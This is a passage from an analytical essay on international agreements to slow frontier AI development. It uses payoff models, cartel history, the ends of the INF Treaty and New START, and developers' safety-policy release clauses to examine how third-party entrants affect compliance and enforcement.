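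Plan A would instead make research public. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter wanted to limit advanced knowledge to researchers with security clearances, with Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another pointed out that if only the two governments knew of a very efficient way to build superintelligence, each could use it secretly. Keeping knowledge from C may therefore make it harder for A and B to trust each other.

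**Incentives to join.** Under MIRI's proposal, new members would receive computing power for approved uses, technical assistance and help with costs. The United States and China would pay for much of the early monitoring, which could otherwise be expensive for small countries. States that stayed out could face sanctions, visa bans and limits on raw materials, and members would ban imports of their AI services. Plan A's clearest benefit for a newcomer is access to published research and the chance to reach the frontier. Countries with smaller programmes could also host data centres. In one version, the United States would build new data centres in Mongolia and China would build them in Canada, so that if the deal collapsed, each could destroy the other's without starting a world war.

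**Action against unsanctioned projects.** Under MIRI's draft, the coalition would respond to anyone who moves towards superintelligence, member or not, first with sanctions, then with cyberattacks, and finally by seizing or disabling hardware. A member that withdrew would have 12 months to help neutralise its advanced AI facilities and would still face these measures if it began racing towards superintelligence.

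A treaty cannot impose duties on a state that has not consented to it, so the coalition would need some other legal basis for attacking an outsider's data centre. The attack could also start a war. The MIRI Technical Governance Team cites the sanctions on North Korea and the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme as precedents, but the sanctions failed to stop North Korea from building a nuclear arsenal.

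Plan A depends on rule-abiding projects staying ahead of secret ones. About 99 per cent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary, and a secret project with smuggled chips could not keep pace. If the deal collapsed, the United States and China would destroy the data centres built since it began. Destroying them would address a broken agreement between members but do little to stop an outsider with its own chips.

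### How hard it is to keep a competitor out

Only a few companies can supply what advanced AI chips require. They include TSMC, ASML, the American firms that design most of the chips, and the three main makers of high-bandwidth memory (SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States). The MIRI Technical Governance Team thinks that if the United States, China and their close allies were in one coalition, it would be virtually impossible for anyone else to make state-of-the-art hardware.

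Preventing entry would be much harder without China. China is slowly developing its own version of each step in the chip supply chain, and smugglers have already brought restricted chips into the country. Developers can also use chips they don't own by renting computing time in foreign data centres. The limits that the United States tightened in November 2026 cover such remote access by Chinese developers. But these limits are meant to exclude China as a competitor, while both proposals need its help. Under MIRI's rules, China could buy monitored chips once it joined, so the United States would have to give up part of its current policy to get China's help in enforcing the new one.

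In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years before the next competitor caught up. These estimates suggest that a joint pause by the two leaders can delay entry longer than a pause by one, but not indefinitely.

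Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make it easier for an entrant to catch up. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, estimates that in 2025 some open models trailed the best closed models by only three months in certain capabilities, while released open models in general trailed by more than six months. An agreement could restrict future releases, but it could not recall models that people have already downloaded.

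The blueprint argues that countries other than the United States and China could build competitive models if they pooled their computing power and talent. It calls them "bridge powers", meaning countries with considerable AI abilities but too few resources to stay at the frontier alone. Its own figures show how far behind they are in computing power:

| Location | AI chips in October 2025, as equivalents of Nvidia's H100 |
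|---|---|
| United States | 1,079,000 |
| China | 231,000 |
| The other six G7 countries | 79,000 |

Five planned European facilities, each with at least 100,000 chips by 2027, could multiply the bridge powers' computing capacity several times over, but frontier training is also becoming more expensive. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run will cost 6.6 billion dollars in 2028, up from about half a billion in 2025, and that the chip cluster used for it will cost about 21 billion. They acknowledge that the partnership would need much more investment to keep up.

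The argument about talent relies on the finding that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. This includes people who were born in those other countries but have long worked for American companies. The figure therefore counts researchers with some tie to another country, not those who would move there.

The United States could probably prevent this entry by withholding chips, since the blueprint assumes continued access to hardware that American companies mostly sell. But some bridge powers also supply the chip industry. The United States cannot easily treat the Netherlands or South Korea as outsiders while relying on ASML's machines and Korean memory. If those two countries kept selling to a partnership of bridge powers, the chip controls would have a large gap. So the states best placed to enter may also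 be the ones whose help A and B most need to keep others out.

Better algorithms could eventually make chip controls less effective. The MIRI Technical Governance Team thinks a state with little computing power would need many years of research to cancel out the coalition's advantage. One commenter on Plan A thought researchers would probably discover a method that made superhuman AI possible on modest hardware, while another attributed about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress to large-scale computing. Chip controls also slow research if most advances require experiments with many chips. Otherwise, the controls could fail suddenly, and the coalition might not know until a new competitor appeared.

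### Protecting incumbents

An agreement that makes entry harder also protects the companies and states that are already ahead. For example, the MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes banning imports of AI services from non-members, partly because outsiders who cut corners on safety could reduce the profits of companies inside the coalition. Lower profits would discourage companies from accepting safety rules, but a cartel would also want to keep out cheaper competitors.

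A limit that applies equally to every country can also favour incumbents. MIRI's draft agreement would stop new training above 10²⁴ operations while letting people continue to use existing AI. A country that had already trained larger models could keep its approved systems, but a newcomer could never train equivalents. The newcomer might receive access to the incumbents' models, but it would then depend on those countries.

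Exclusion could also push outsiders to form a rival bloc. Suppose that each of several outsiders would get a payoff of 1 by developing AI alone, 2 by joining A and B, and 3 by pooling resources with the other outsiders. If A and B impose a trade ban that lowers an isolated outsider's payoff by 2, staying alone is worth −1. But members of a bloc can trade with one another, so the ban might lower each member's payoff by only 0.5. Each would still get 2.5 and refuse to join A and B. A penalty large enough to make an isolated outsider join may therefore fail against a bloc.

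The Oxford blueprint gives some evidence that this could happen, since one of its main reasons for a joint programme is that the United States or China could restrict other countries' access to AI. The commenter who wanted to stop the spread of AI knowledge also conceded that keeping American research from foreign governments encourages them to invest more in their own. Competing offers to the European Union show that outsiders may have more than one bloc to choose from, though none has yet produced a rival frontier programme.

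Supporters of an agreement can reply that a pact open to everyone on equal terms is not a cartel. Members of a cartel normally lose when it admits a competitor. If two members share a profit of 10 equally, each gets 5, and if a third joins without increasing the profit, each gets about 3.3. A safety agreement can become more valuable as it grows, because each new member removes a source of danger. In the three-party example, C's membership raised the total from 10 to 12, so A and B could give C the extra 2 and still have 10 between them.

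The original parties would also have to accept real limits. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would give up the American lead in AI and impose costs on industry and financial markets, so it is unlikely to be a scheme for increasing profits. Kokotajlo points out that AI is far more dangerous to its owner than a nuclear weapon is, so the leading powers have a reason to restrain themselves even without a third competitor. The NPT looks more like a cartel because it let five states keep nuclear weapons while denying them to everyone else.

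A country that joins an agreement later could face the same limits as the founders but have little say over later rules. MIRI's agreement would start with a governing council of only the United States and China. Other states with significant power or leverage might join the council, but Scher and colleagues want to keep it small so that it can act quickly. Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies, and there would be no single global regulator. However, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the scenario, objects that Plan A's international body, the Consortium, would weigh each country's bargaining power when making decisions.

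The import ban would be easier to defend if it exempted foreign services that met the coalition's safety standards, as the Montreal Protocol exempted non-members that complied with its limits. Such an exemption would require inspections, and outsiders might resist them for the same reasons they resisted joining. The original parties could also promise every state that accepts monitoring the right to buy chips, and give later members a vote on changes to the limits. A and B would give up some control under these terms, so C could judge from their willingness to grant them how much they valued C's restraint over their own lead.

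## Compliance after a new rival appears

A signed agreement lasts only while each party does better by keeping it than by breaking it. A new rival can change that without joining, because it affects what the original parties get from complying, cheating or returning to a race.

### The compliance condition

Suppose A and B each choose every year whether to comply or cheat. T is what a party gets in a year when it cheats and the other complies. M is what each gets when both comply, and P is what each gets when both race. (Textbooks usually write C for M, but C is the entrant here.) If A cheats, B finds out at the end of the year and both race from then on.

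The weight on the future, δ, is how much A values a payoff next year compared with the same payoff now. Complying for good is worth M / (1 − δ) to A. Cheating is worth T now and P in every later year. A therefore complies if

M / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ)

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (T − M) / (T − P)

With T = 8, M = 5 and P = 2, the weight must be at least 3/6, or 0.5. An outsider can change any of the three payoffs:

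| What the outsider does | T | M | P | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 5 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Makes mutual compliance less valuable | 8 | 4 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Makes compliance less valuable and racing worse | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Makes only racing worse | 8 | 5 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Makes compliance less valuable and takes part of a cheater's lead | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 |

An outsider sometimes makes compliance easier to sustain. If it makes a race disastrous for A and B but leaves the value of their deal intact, they need less patience than before to keep complying.

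C can also make the future count for less to A. Suppose A's patience alone would give δ = 0.9, but each year there is a chance that C wins the AI race and makes the agreement irrelevant. A's effective δ is then 0.9 times the chance that C does not win that year. With a cutoff of 0.5, A will comply as long as C's yearly chance of winning is below about 44 per cent. If C has also raised the cutoff to 0.67, the limit falls to about 26 per cent.

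Slow detection makes the condition harder to meet. If B needs k years to discover a breach, A collects T in each of those years, and δ in the condition becomes δᵏ. With the original payoffs and a delay of two years, δ must be at least about 0.71 instead of 0.5. Two papers from the autumn of 2026 examine this problem for AI.

### When firms pace and when they race

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh return to the two-firm race of *Racing to Ruin*, but a firm that stops can now start again. The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research can handle, and it advances at a fixed fraction g of full speed. A disaster is possible only when the more advanced firm is above the threshold. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own technology advances and shrinks at rate β as its rival's technology advances. Pacing means advancing no faster than the safety threshold.

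What the firms can sustain depends on how dangerous a race would be:

| Risk from racing | Stable behaviour |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth each firm gets when both race instead of pace. If the risk is below this cutoff, both firms do better racing than pacing together. The upper cutoff is the growth a firm gives up by slowing down alone. Between the cutoffs, both firms would prefer to pace together, but neither wants to slow down while its rival keeps racing.

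With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, the risk is 0.9 and one firm has a small lead. If the leader slows down until a racing rival catches up, it gets 0.340 per unit of its current profit, compared with 0.345 if it races immediately. It therefore races, although both firms would do better by pacing together. Faster safety progress, higher risk and more patience all make pacing easier to sustain.

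In the middle range, a threat can hold the agreement together. Both firms pace as long as neither has departed from the plan, and both race forever after any departure. The threat works less well if a firm can hide its progress in models it has not yet released. The paper gives a formula for the longest lag between internal development and discovery at which pacing survives. If risk is constant above the threshold and both firms discount the future at a rate of 3, the formula gives these limits:

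| Risk from racing | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

The lags are in the model's own units of time and cannot be converted into months. In the model, firms can tolerate slower detection when a race is more dangerous. Racing together remains stable at every lag, so a short lag makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside each laboratory could shorten or remove the lag. This is a reason to start with evaluators, as Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to do, before trying to agree on a speed.

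The model has only two firms, so the effect of a third, C, is an inference. If C is already at the safety threshold and races whatever the others do, C alone determines the danger. Pacing would then lower A's and B's profits without reducing the risk, so both should race. If C is behind, pacing can keep A and B safe until C passes the threshold. But A and B would both know roughly when that will happen and would expect a race then anyway, so the threat of a future race would do little to deter either from racing sooner.

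A third firm that joins the pact and keeps to it can have the opposite effect. If β is 0.5 for each rival and the risk is 0.9, two firms can sustain pacing with a lag of up to 0.40, and three can sustain it with a lag of up to 0.61, because each firm loses more in a race against two rivals than in a race against one. This assumes that all three would discover a breach equally quickly and know who had committed it.

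### Why time to respond runs out

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how long two countries could keep up a verified pause. He assumes that both stop advancing their AI capabilities but continue safety research, and that their computing power keeps doubling every six months. If one country secretly resumes development, the other has a response window in which to notice and restart before it loses its position.

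In Gan's model, the follower is six months behind the leader. It would need 12 months to catch up even if the leader stopped, because about four fifths of its initial progress comes from absorbing the leader's discoveries, and there is less to absorb as the gap closes. The gap stays the same during a pause, but a secret programme that starts later in the pause has more chips and catches up faster.

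Monitoring must therefore become more intensive. In Gan's example, cheating pays 3.2, mutual compliance 2.5 and a race 1.0. Applying the compliance condition to these payoffs gives (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0), or about 0.32. In this model, 32 per cent is the chance of being caught in time that makes cheating no better than complying. If inspectors make m findings a month on average and the window is w months, they catch a cheat in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw). The required monitoring is then

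m ≥ 0.383 / w

Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating and loses 27 × m from monitoring, where m is the number of findings a month, so neither will accept more than 1.5 / 27 ≈ 0.056 findings a month. At that rate, the window must be at least 6.89 months.

| Month of the pause | Response window | Findings needed per month | Can the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | Yes |
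| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | No |

The agreement can last until month 18.9, when the window falls below 6.89 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. If a country needs two months to restart its programme after a warning, the agreement can last only until month 10.9. If the two countries also commit to equal safety research and verify it, cooperation becomes more valuable and the agreement can last until month 25.5.

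Rivals with similar capabilities have less time to respond to cheating. A follower that is six months behind the leader but has as much computing power would need only 4.4 months to catch up, because it relies on its own research, which does not slow down as the gap narrows. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. That is more than either country would pay for, so the agreement could not start unless monitoring became cheaper. Two countries with equal capabilities have no gap to close. Gan finds that they can keep an agreement only if a cheat needs a long lead to gain a decisive advantage. If that lead takes 12 months of full-speed progress, the agreement can last until month 12.4, but if it takes six, the agreement cannot start.

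The dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. He also assumes that overtaking a paused leader is decisive in itself, although in his simulation the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced stage first. When he uses the much higher risks of the scenario on which he bases the model, a race is at first so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breach. Its threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement can hold only from then until month 10.4. The result that matters for negotiators is that, if computing power keeps growing, inspections that are sufficient at the start of a pause may not be sufficient two years later.

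Gan's game has only two countries, A and B, but his formulas can give a rough idea of what a third programme, C, would do. Suppose C stays outside the agreement and reduces the value of mutual compliance from 2.5 to 2.2, while the other payoffs stay the same. Cheating becomes relatively more attractive, and A and B will spend less on monitoring. The window they need rises to 13.6 months, which is more than they have even on the first day. If C also lowers the payoff from a race by 0.3, they need 9.2 months and the agreement can last until about month 10.

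If C joins instead, inspectors have three programmes to cover. If this raises each member's monitoring cost by half, the window needed rises to 10.3 months and the agreement lasts a little under six months. C's membership could also make cooperation more valuable, and a 50% larger gain would offset the cost of the extra inspections. The member that could break out fastest would set the standard for everyone, so if C could catch up in 4.4 months, B's needing 12 would not help much.

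### What a third member does to enforcement

Apart from inspection costs, a third member also makes violations harder to attribute. An honest member that learns of a real breach knows who committed it if the pact has two members, but has two suspects if the pact has three. For example, if investigators found a store of undeclared chips in a country outside the pact, A might know that the chips were not its own but be unable to tell whether they belonged to B or C.

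The usual punishment, a return to racing, would hurt both suspects, B and C. If only C had cheated, B would still lose as much as C, which gives B less reason to comply. Suppose B values a payoff next year at 0.6 times the same payoff today, and complies only if this weight is at least 0.5. If B sees a 20 per cent chance each year that someone else's breach will end the agreement, its effective weight falls to 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and it will cheat.

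A third programme also raises the risk that a false alarm will end the agreement. Suppose each programme has a 5 per cent chance each year of setting off a false alarm, and any alarm ends the agreement. A pact with two programmes then has about a 60 per cent chance of lasting five years, compared with about 46 per cent for a pact with three. Members can reduce this risk by investigating before they react and by choosing penalties that affect only the party responsible. For example, A could stop delivering chips to C but keep its other promises to B. Such a penalty requires A and B to agree that C is guilty, though, and either might protect C for its own reasons.

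Cartels, groups of companies that agree to limit competition, show how membership affects the temptation to cheat. In the standard model, n firms share a monopoly profit equally. A firm that cheats takes the entire profit once, and nobody makes any profit afterwards. The compliance condition then becomes

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

For collusion to last, two firms must give future profits a weight of at least 0.5, three firms 0.67 and four firms 0.75. Each additional member reduces what the others earn by complying but not what they could earn by cheating. In a safety agreement, a new member can increase the total benefit, so the required weight need not rise as quickly.

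### What ended real cartels

Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, reviewed studies of why cartels collapsed. In the case studies, which covered 19 industries, the arrival of new competitors was the main cause in just over a third of the episodes, bargaining problems in about a quarter, and cheating in fewer than a tenth.

Studies that compare many international cartels at once give a different picture. Levenstein and Suslow report these figures from four samples, which Eckbo, Griffin and Suslow collected:

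| Cartel episodes | Ended by entry or substitute products | Ended by cheating or disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | 26% | 44% |
| 29 | 41% | 59% |
| 54 | 33% | 33% |
| 71 | 16% | 24% |

The two sets of results contradict each other less than they appear to. The larger samples combine secret cheating with open disagreement over market shares, while the case studies separate them. The case studies also count a collapse as a bargaining problem if members invited an entrant to join but could not agree on its share, so their figure for entry understates the damage newcomers did. Case studies can usually trace a collapse in more detail, but these cover only 19 industries, which are not a representative sample. Together, the results suggest that entry did more damage than secret cheating, and that disputes over terms may have done as much as entry.

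Levenstein and Suslow's later study, *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2010), covers 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had caught since 1990. Antitrust action ended almost 80 per cent of them, so the sample is little help in estimating how often entry or cheating destroys a cartel that the law leaves alone. However, cartels in vitamins B1, B2 and B6 are clear examples of entry, as they ended mainly because Chinese exports grew. China's share of the world market for vitamin B6 rose from 3 per cent in 1991 to 48 per cent in 1993, and the cartel's members gave up their agreement the following year.

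Many of the 81 cartels survived cheating for years. About a third had arrangements to compensate a member whose sales differed from its agreed share, and these cartels were significantly less likely to break up. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to break up, though this may partly be because cartels already in trouble retaliate more often. Still, the finding is a reason to doubt that an agreement should rely on the threat of permanent racing. The Levenstein and Suslow review describes gentler methods. The American sugar producers' association acted as a court in which an accused firm could prove its innocence, and bromine producers usually settled violations with a negotiated payment.

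The comparison between cartels and AI agreements is an inference, but in both, the members' success makes entry more rewarding. A cartel attracts entrants by raising prices, and a pause could attract them by giving an outsider the chance to take the lead. Entry also becomes more likely over time as outsiders respond, while bargaining sometimes gets easier as members learn to work together. An AI agreement that survives its first year might therefore face less danger from its members and more from newcomers.

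### China and the end of the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. China never joined, and over the following decades it built a large force of missiles in the banned range. In 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told Congress that about 95 per cent of China's missile force would have violated the treaty if China had been a member.

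This reduced the value of compliance for both members. Russian leaders complained that countries near Russia could have missiles that Russia could not. In 2007, Russia and the United States together called on other states to accept the ban, but none did.

In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Russia denied it and said that American missile-defence launchers broke the treaty. The United States stayed in for another four years while it tried to bring Russia back into compliance. In October 2018 Donald Trump announced that the United States would leave, citing both Russia's violation and China's freedom to build such missiles. In its formal notice of February 2019, the United States cited only Russia's breach. The treaty ended in August, and the American defence secretary said the next day that he wanted to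 place new missiles in Asia.

Russia's conduct was the more direct cause of the US withdrawal. It gave the United States legal grounds to leave and the support of its NATO allies, who accepted that Russia had broken the treaty. China had been adding missiles for many years without causing the United States to withdraw. But after Russia broke the treaty, China's missiles made it less worth saving, because leaving would give the United States new military options in Asia. In terms of the compliance condition, China's buildup lowered the value of returning to mutual compliance after Russia had cheated.

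### China and the end of New START

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each. It expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026).

No outsider caused the treaty to expire. It allowed only one five-year extension, which the two governments had used in 2021 (DiNanno, 2026, *Statement by U.S. Under Secretary of State for Arms Control*). They could still choose to keep to its limits. Vladimir Putin had offered to do so for another year if the United States did the same, to allow time for negotiations, but Trump declined (Arms Control Association, 2026, *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*).

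China was central to the American explanation. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said on 4 February that real arms control was now impossible without China because of its growing stockpile. *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach* (Kimball, 2026) took this as confirmation that Trump was giving up the bilateral limits because he wanted to address China's nuclear force. China's arsenal had grown from about 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600, by the Los Angeles Times count. Its entire stockpile was still less than half of what New START let each member deploy. China refused to join three-way talks and in November was still citing its smaller arsenal, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026).

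Russia had also given Washington reasons to let the limits expire. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023. With another year of limits, neither side could have checked on the ground that the other was complying. Ahram Online's *US urges new three-way nuclear deal with Russia and China* quotes DiNanno complaining of "serial Russian violations". He also called Russia's larger number of short-range nuclear weapons, which the treaty did not cover, an "intolerable disadvantage". According to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, his two priorities were covering all Russian nuclear weapons and addressing China's nuclear growth.

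China probably played a larger role in the end of New START than in the end of the INF Treaty. Russia had offered to keep the main limits, and the American government cited China as its reason for wanting a different agreement. But Russian conduct had made the offer less valuable, and the United States would have wanted an agreement to cover short-range weapons even if China had no nuclear arsenal. It is impossible to know whether Trump would have accepted the offer if inspections had still been running.

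Bringing in one outsider also led to demands for others. Russia said that a new treaty would have to take account of the French and British arsenals, according to Fakti.bg's *Reuters* (2026), which relays the news agency's report. American officials met Russian and Chinese officials separately in Geneva in late February and also spoke with Britain and France. The two-party negotiation now might need five parties. By December, the three largest powers had a more modest subject, nuclear risk reduction, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) indicates.

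An AI agreement with a fixed end date could run into the same difficulty. At renewal, either party can refuse to renew unless an outsider joins, even if that outsider doesn't want to. If the existing limits then lapse, the outsider will have ended them by refusing to negotiate.

### Clauses that release a party when a rival advances

Negotiators can specify in advance how members may respond to an outsider's progress. The INF Treaty, New START and the Non-Proliferation Treaty all let a member withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. Each government judges this for itself, and an outsider's weapons programme could qualify. Withdrawal ends all of the departing state's obligations under the treaty, including those the outsider has not affected.

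The naval treaties of the 1930s had a more limited remedy. Under the London Naval Treaty of 1930, Britain, the United States and Japan could exceed their limits if a country not bound by those limits built enough ships to threaten their security. A state that exceeded its limits had to tell the other two, which could then increase their own fleets in proportion. The clause mainly concerned France and Italy, which had not accepted the same restrictions.

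Britain, the United States and France signed a second treaty in 1936, after Japan had walked out of the negotiations. The treaty limited battleships to 35,000 tons. In 1938 Japan refused to say whether it was building larger ships, so the three members used a similar clause to raise their limit to 45,000 tons, which kept a common limit in place for a while. Japan was in fact building battleships of more than 60,000 tons.

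AI developers have written similar conditions into their safety policies. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in the relevant area if another developer creates or releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. It also promises to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

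Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain a similar provision. Under the October 2024 version, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, and would then press the US government to regulate. In version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, Anthropic says it would delay development if it considered the risk of catastrophe significant and was clearly ahead of its competitors, but it no longer promises to pause without such a lead.

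| Commitment | What triggers release | What is then allowed | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms control treaties | Extraordinary events that threaten supreme interests | Full withdrawal after notice | The withdrawing state |
| London Naval Treaty, 1930 | New ships built by a country outside the limits | A larger fleet, with proportional increases for the others | The threatened state |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival's highly capable system without comparable safeguards | Weaker safeguards, but still stronger than the rival's | OpenAI |
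| Anthropic, February 2026 | The lack of a clear lead | Continued development | Anthropic |

A fast but careful entrant would not release OpenAI from any commitment, because the entrant's safeguards would be comparable, but it could release Anthropic from its promise to delay simply by catching up. Anthropic's condition reflects the concern that stopping alone may achieve little, but it also means that the promise has the least effect in a close race, when competitive pressure is strongest.

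A release clause might deter C in the same way as a participation threshold, because C would lose the benefit of the members' restraint by racing. Like the threshold, it works only if A and B are willing to carry out the threat. In the example at the beginning of this section, an outsider reduced the value of mutual compliance from 5 to 4, but a race was still worth only 2, so A and B would do better to keep their agreement even after C had advanced. The threat becomes believable only once C has made restraint worse than racing for A and B, and by then C may have a lead it will not give up.

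The clause could also give C control over an agreement it has not signed. If C wants to end cooperation between A and B, it can announce a large training run, or let them suspect one, and wait for them to invoke the clause. A and B could guard against this by requiring evidence of an advance. But they could not inspect C's programme, so they might have to choose between acting on a rumour and waiting too long.

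Letting one member invoke the clause alone creates a further danger. C's progress might give A a lawful excuse to do what would otherwise be cheating, and take the payoff of 8 while B still complied. B would expect this and might leave first. Among companies, if C weakens its safeguards, A may respond by weakening its own, and B may then cite A's decision to justify doing the same. OpenAI's promise to stay above its rival's standard slows this decline but still ties its minimum to the least careful competitor.

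A clause is harder to abuse in this way if A and B must invoke it together and it loosens only the limit that C has made useless. For example, if C trained a system larger than the agreement allows, A and B could raise their size limit but keep their inspections, incident warnings and pre-release tests. They could also restore the old limit if C later accepted it, which would give C a reason to join.
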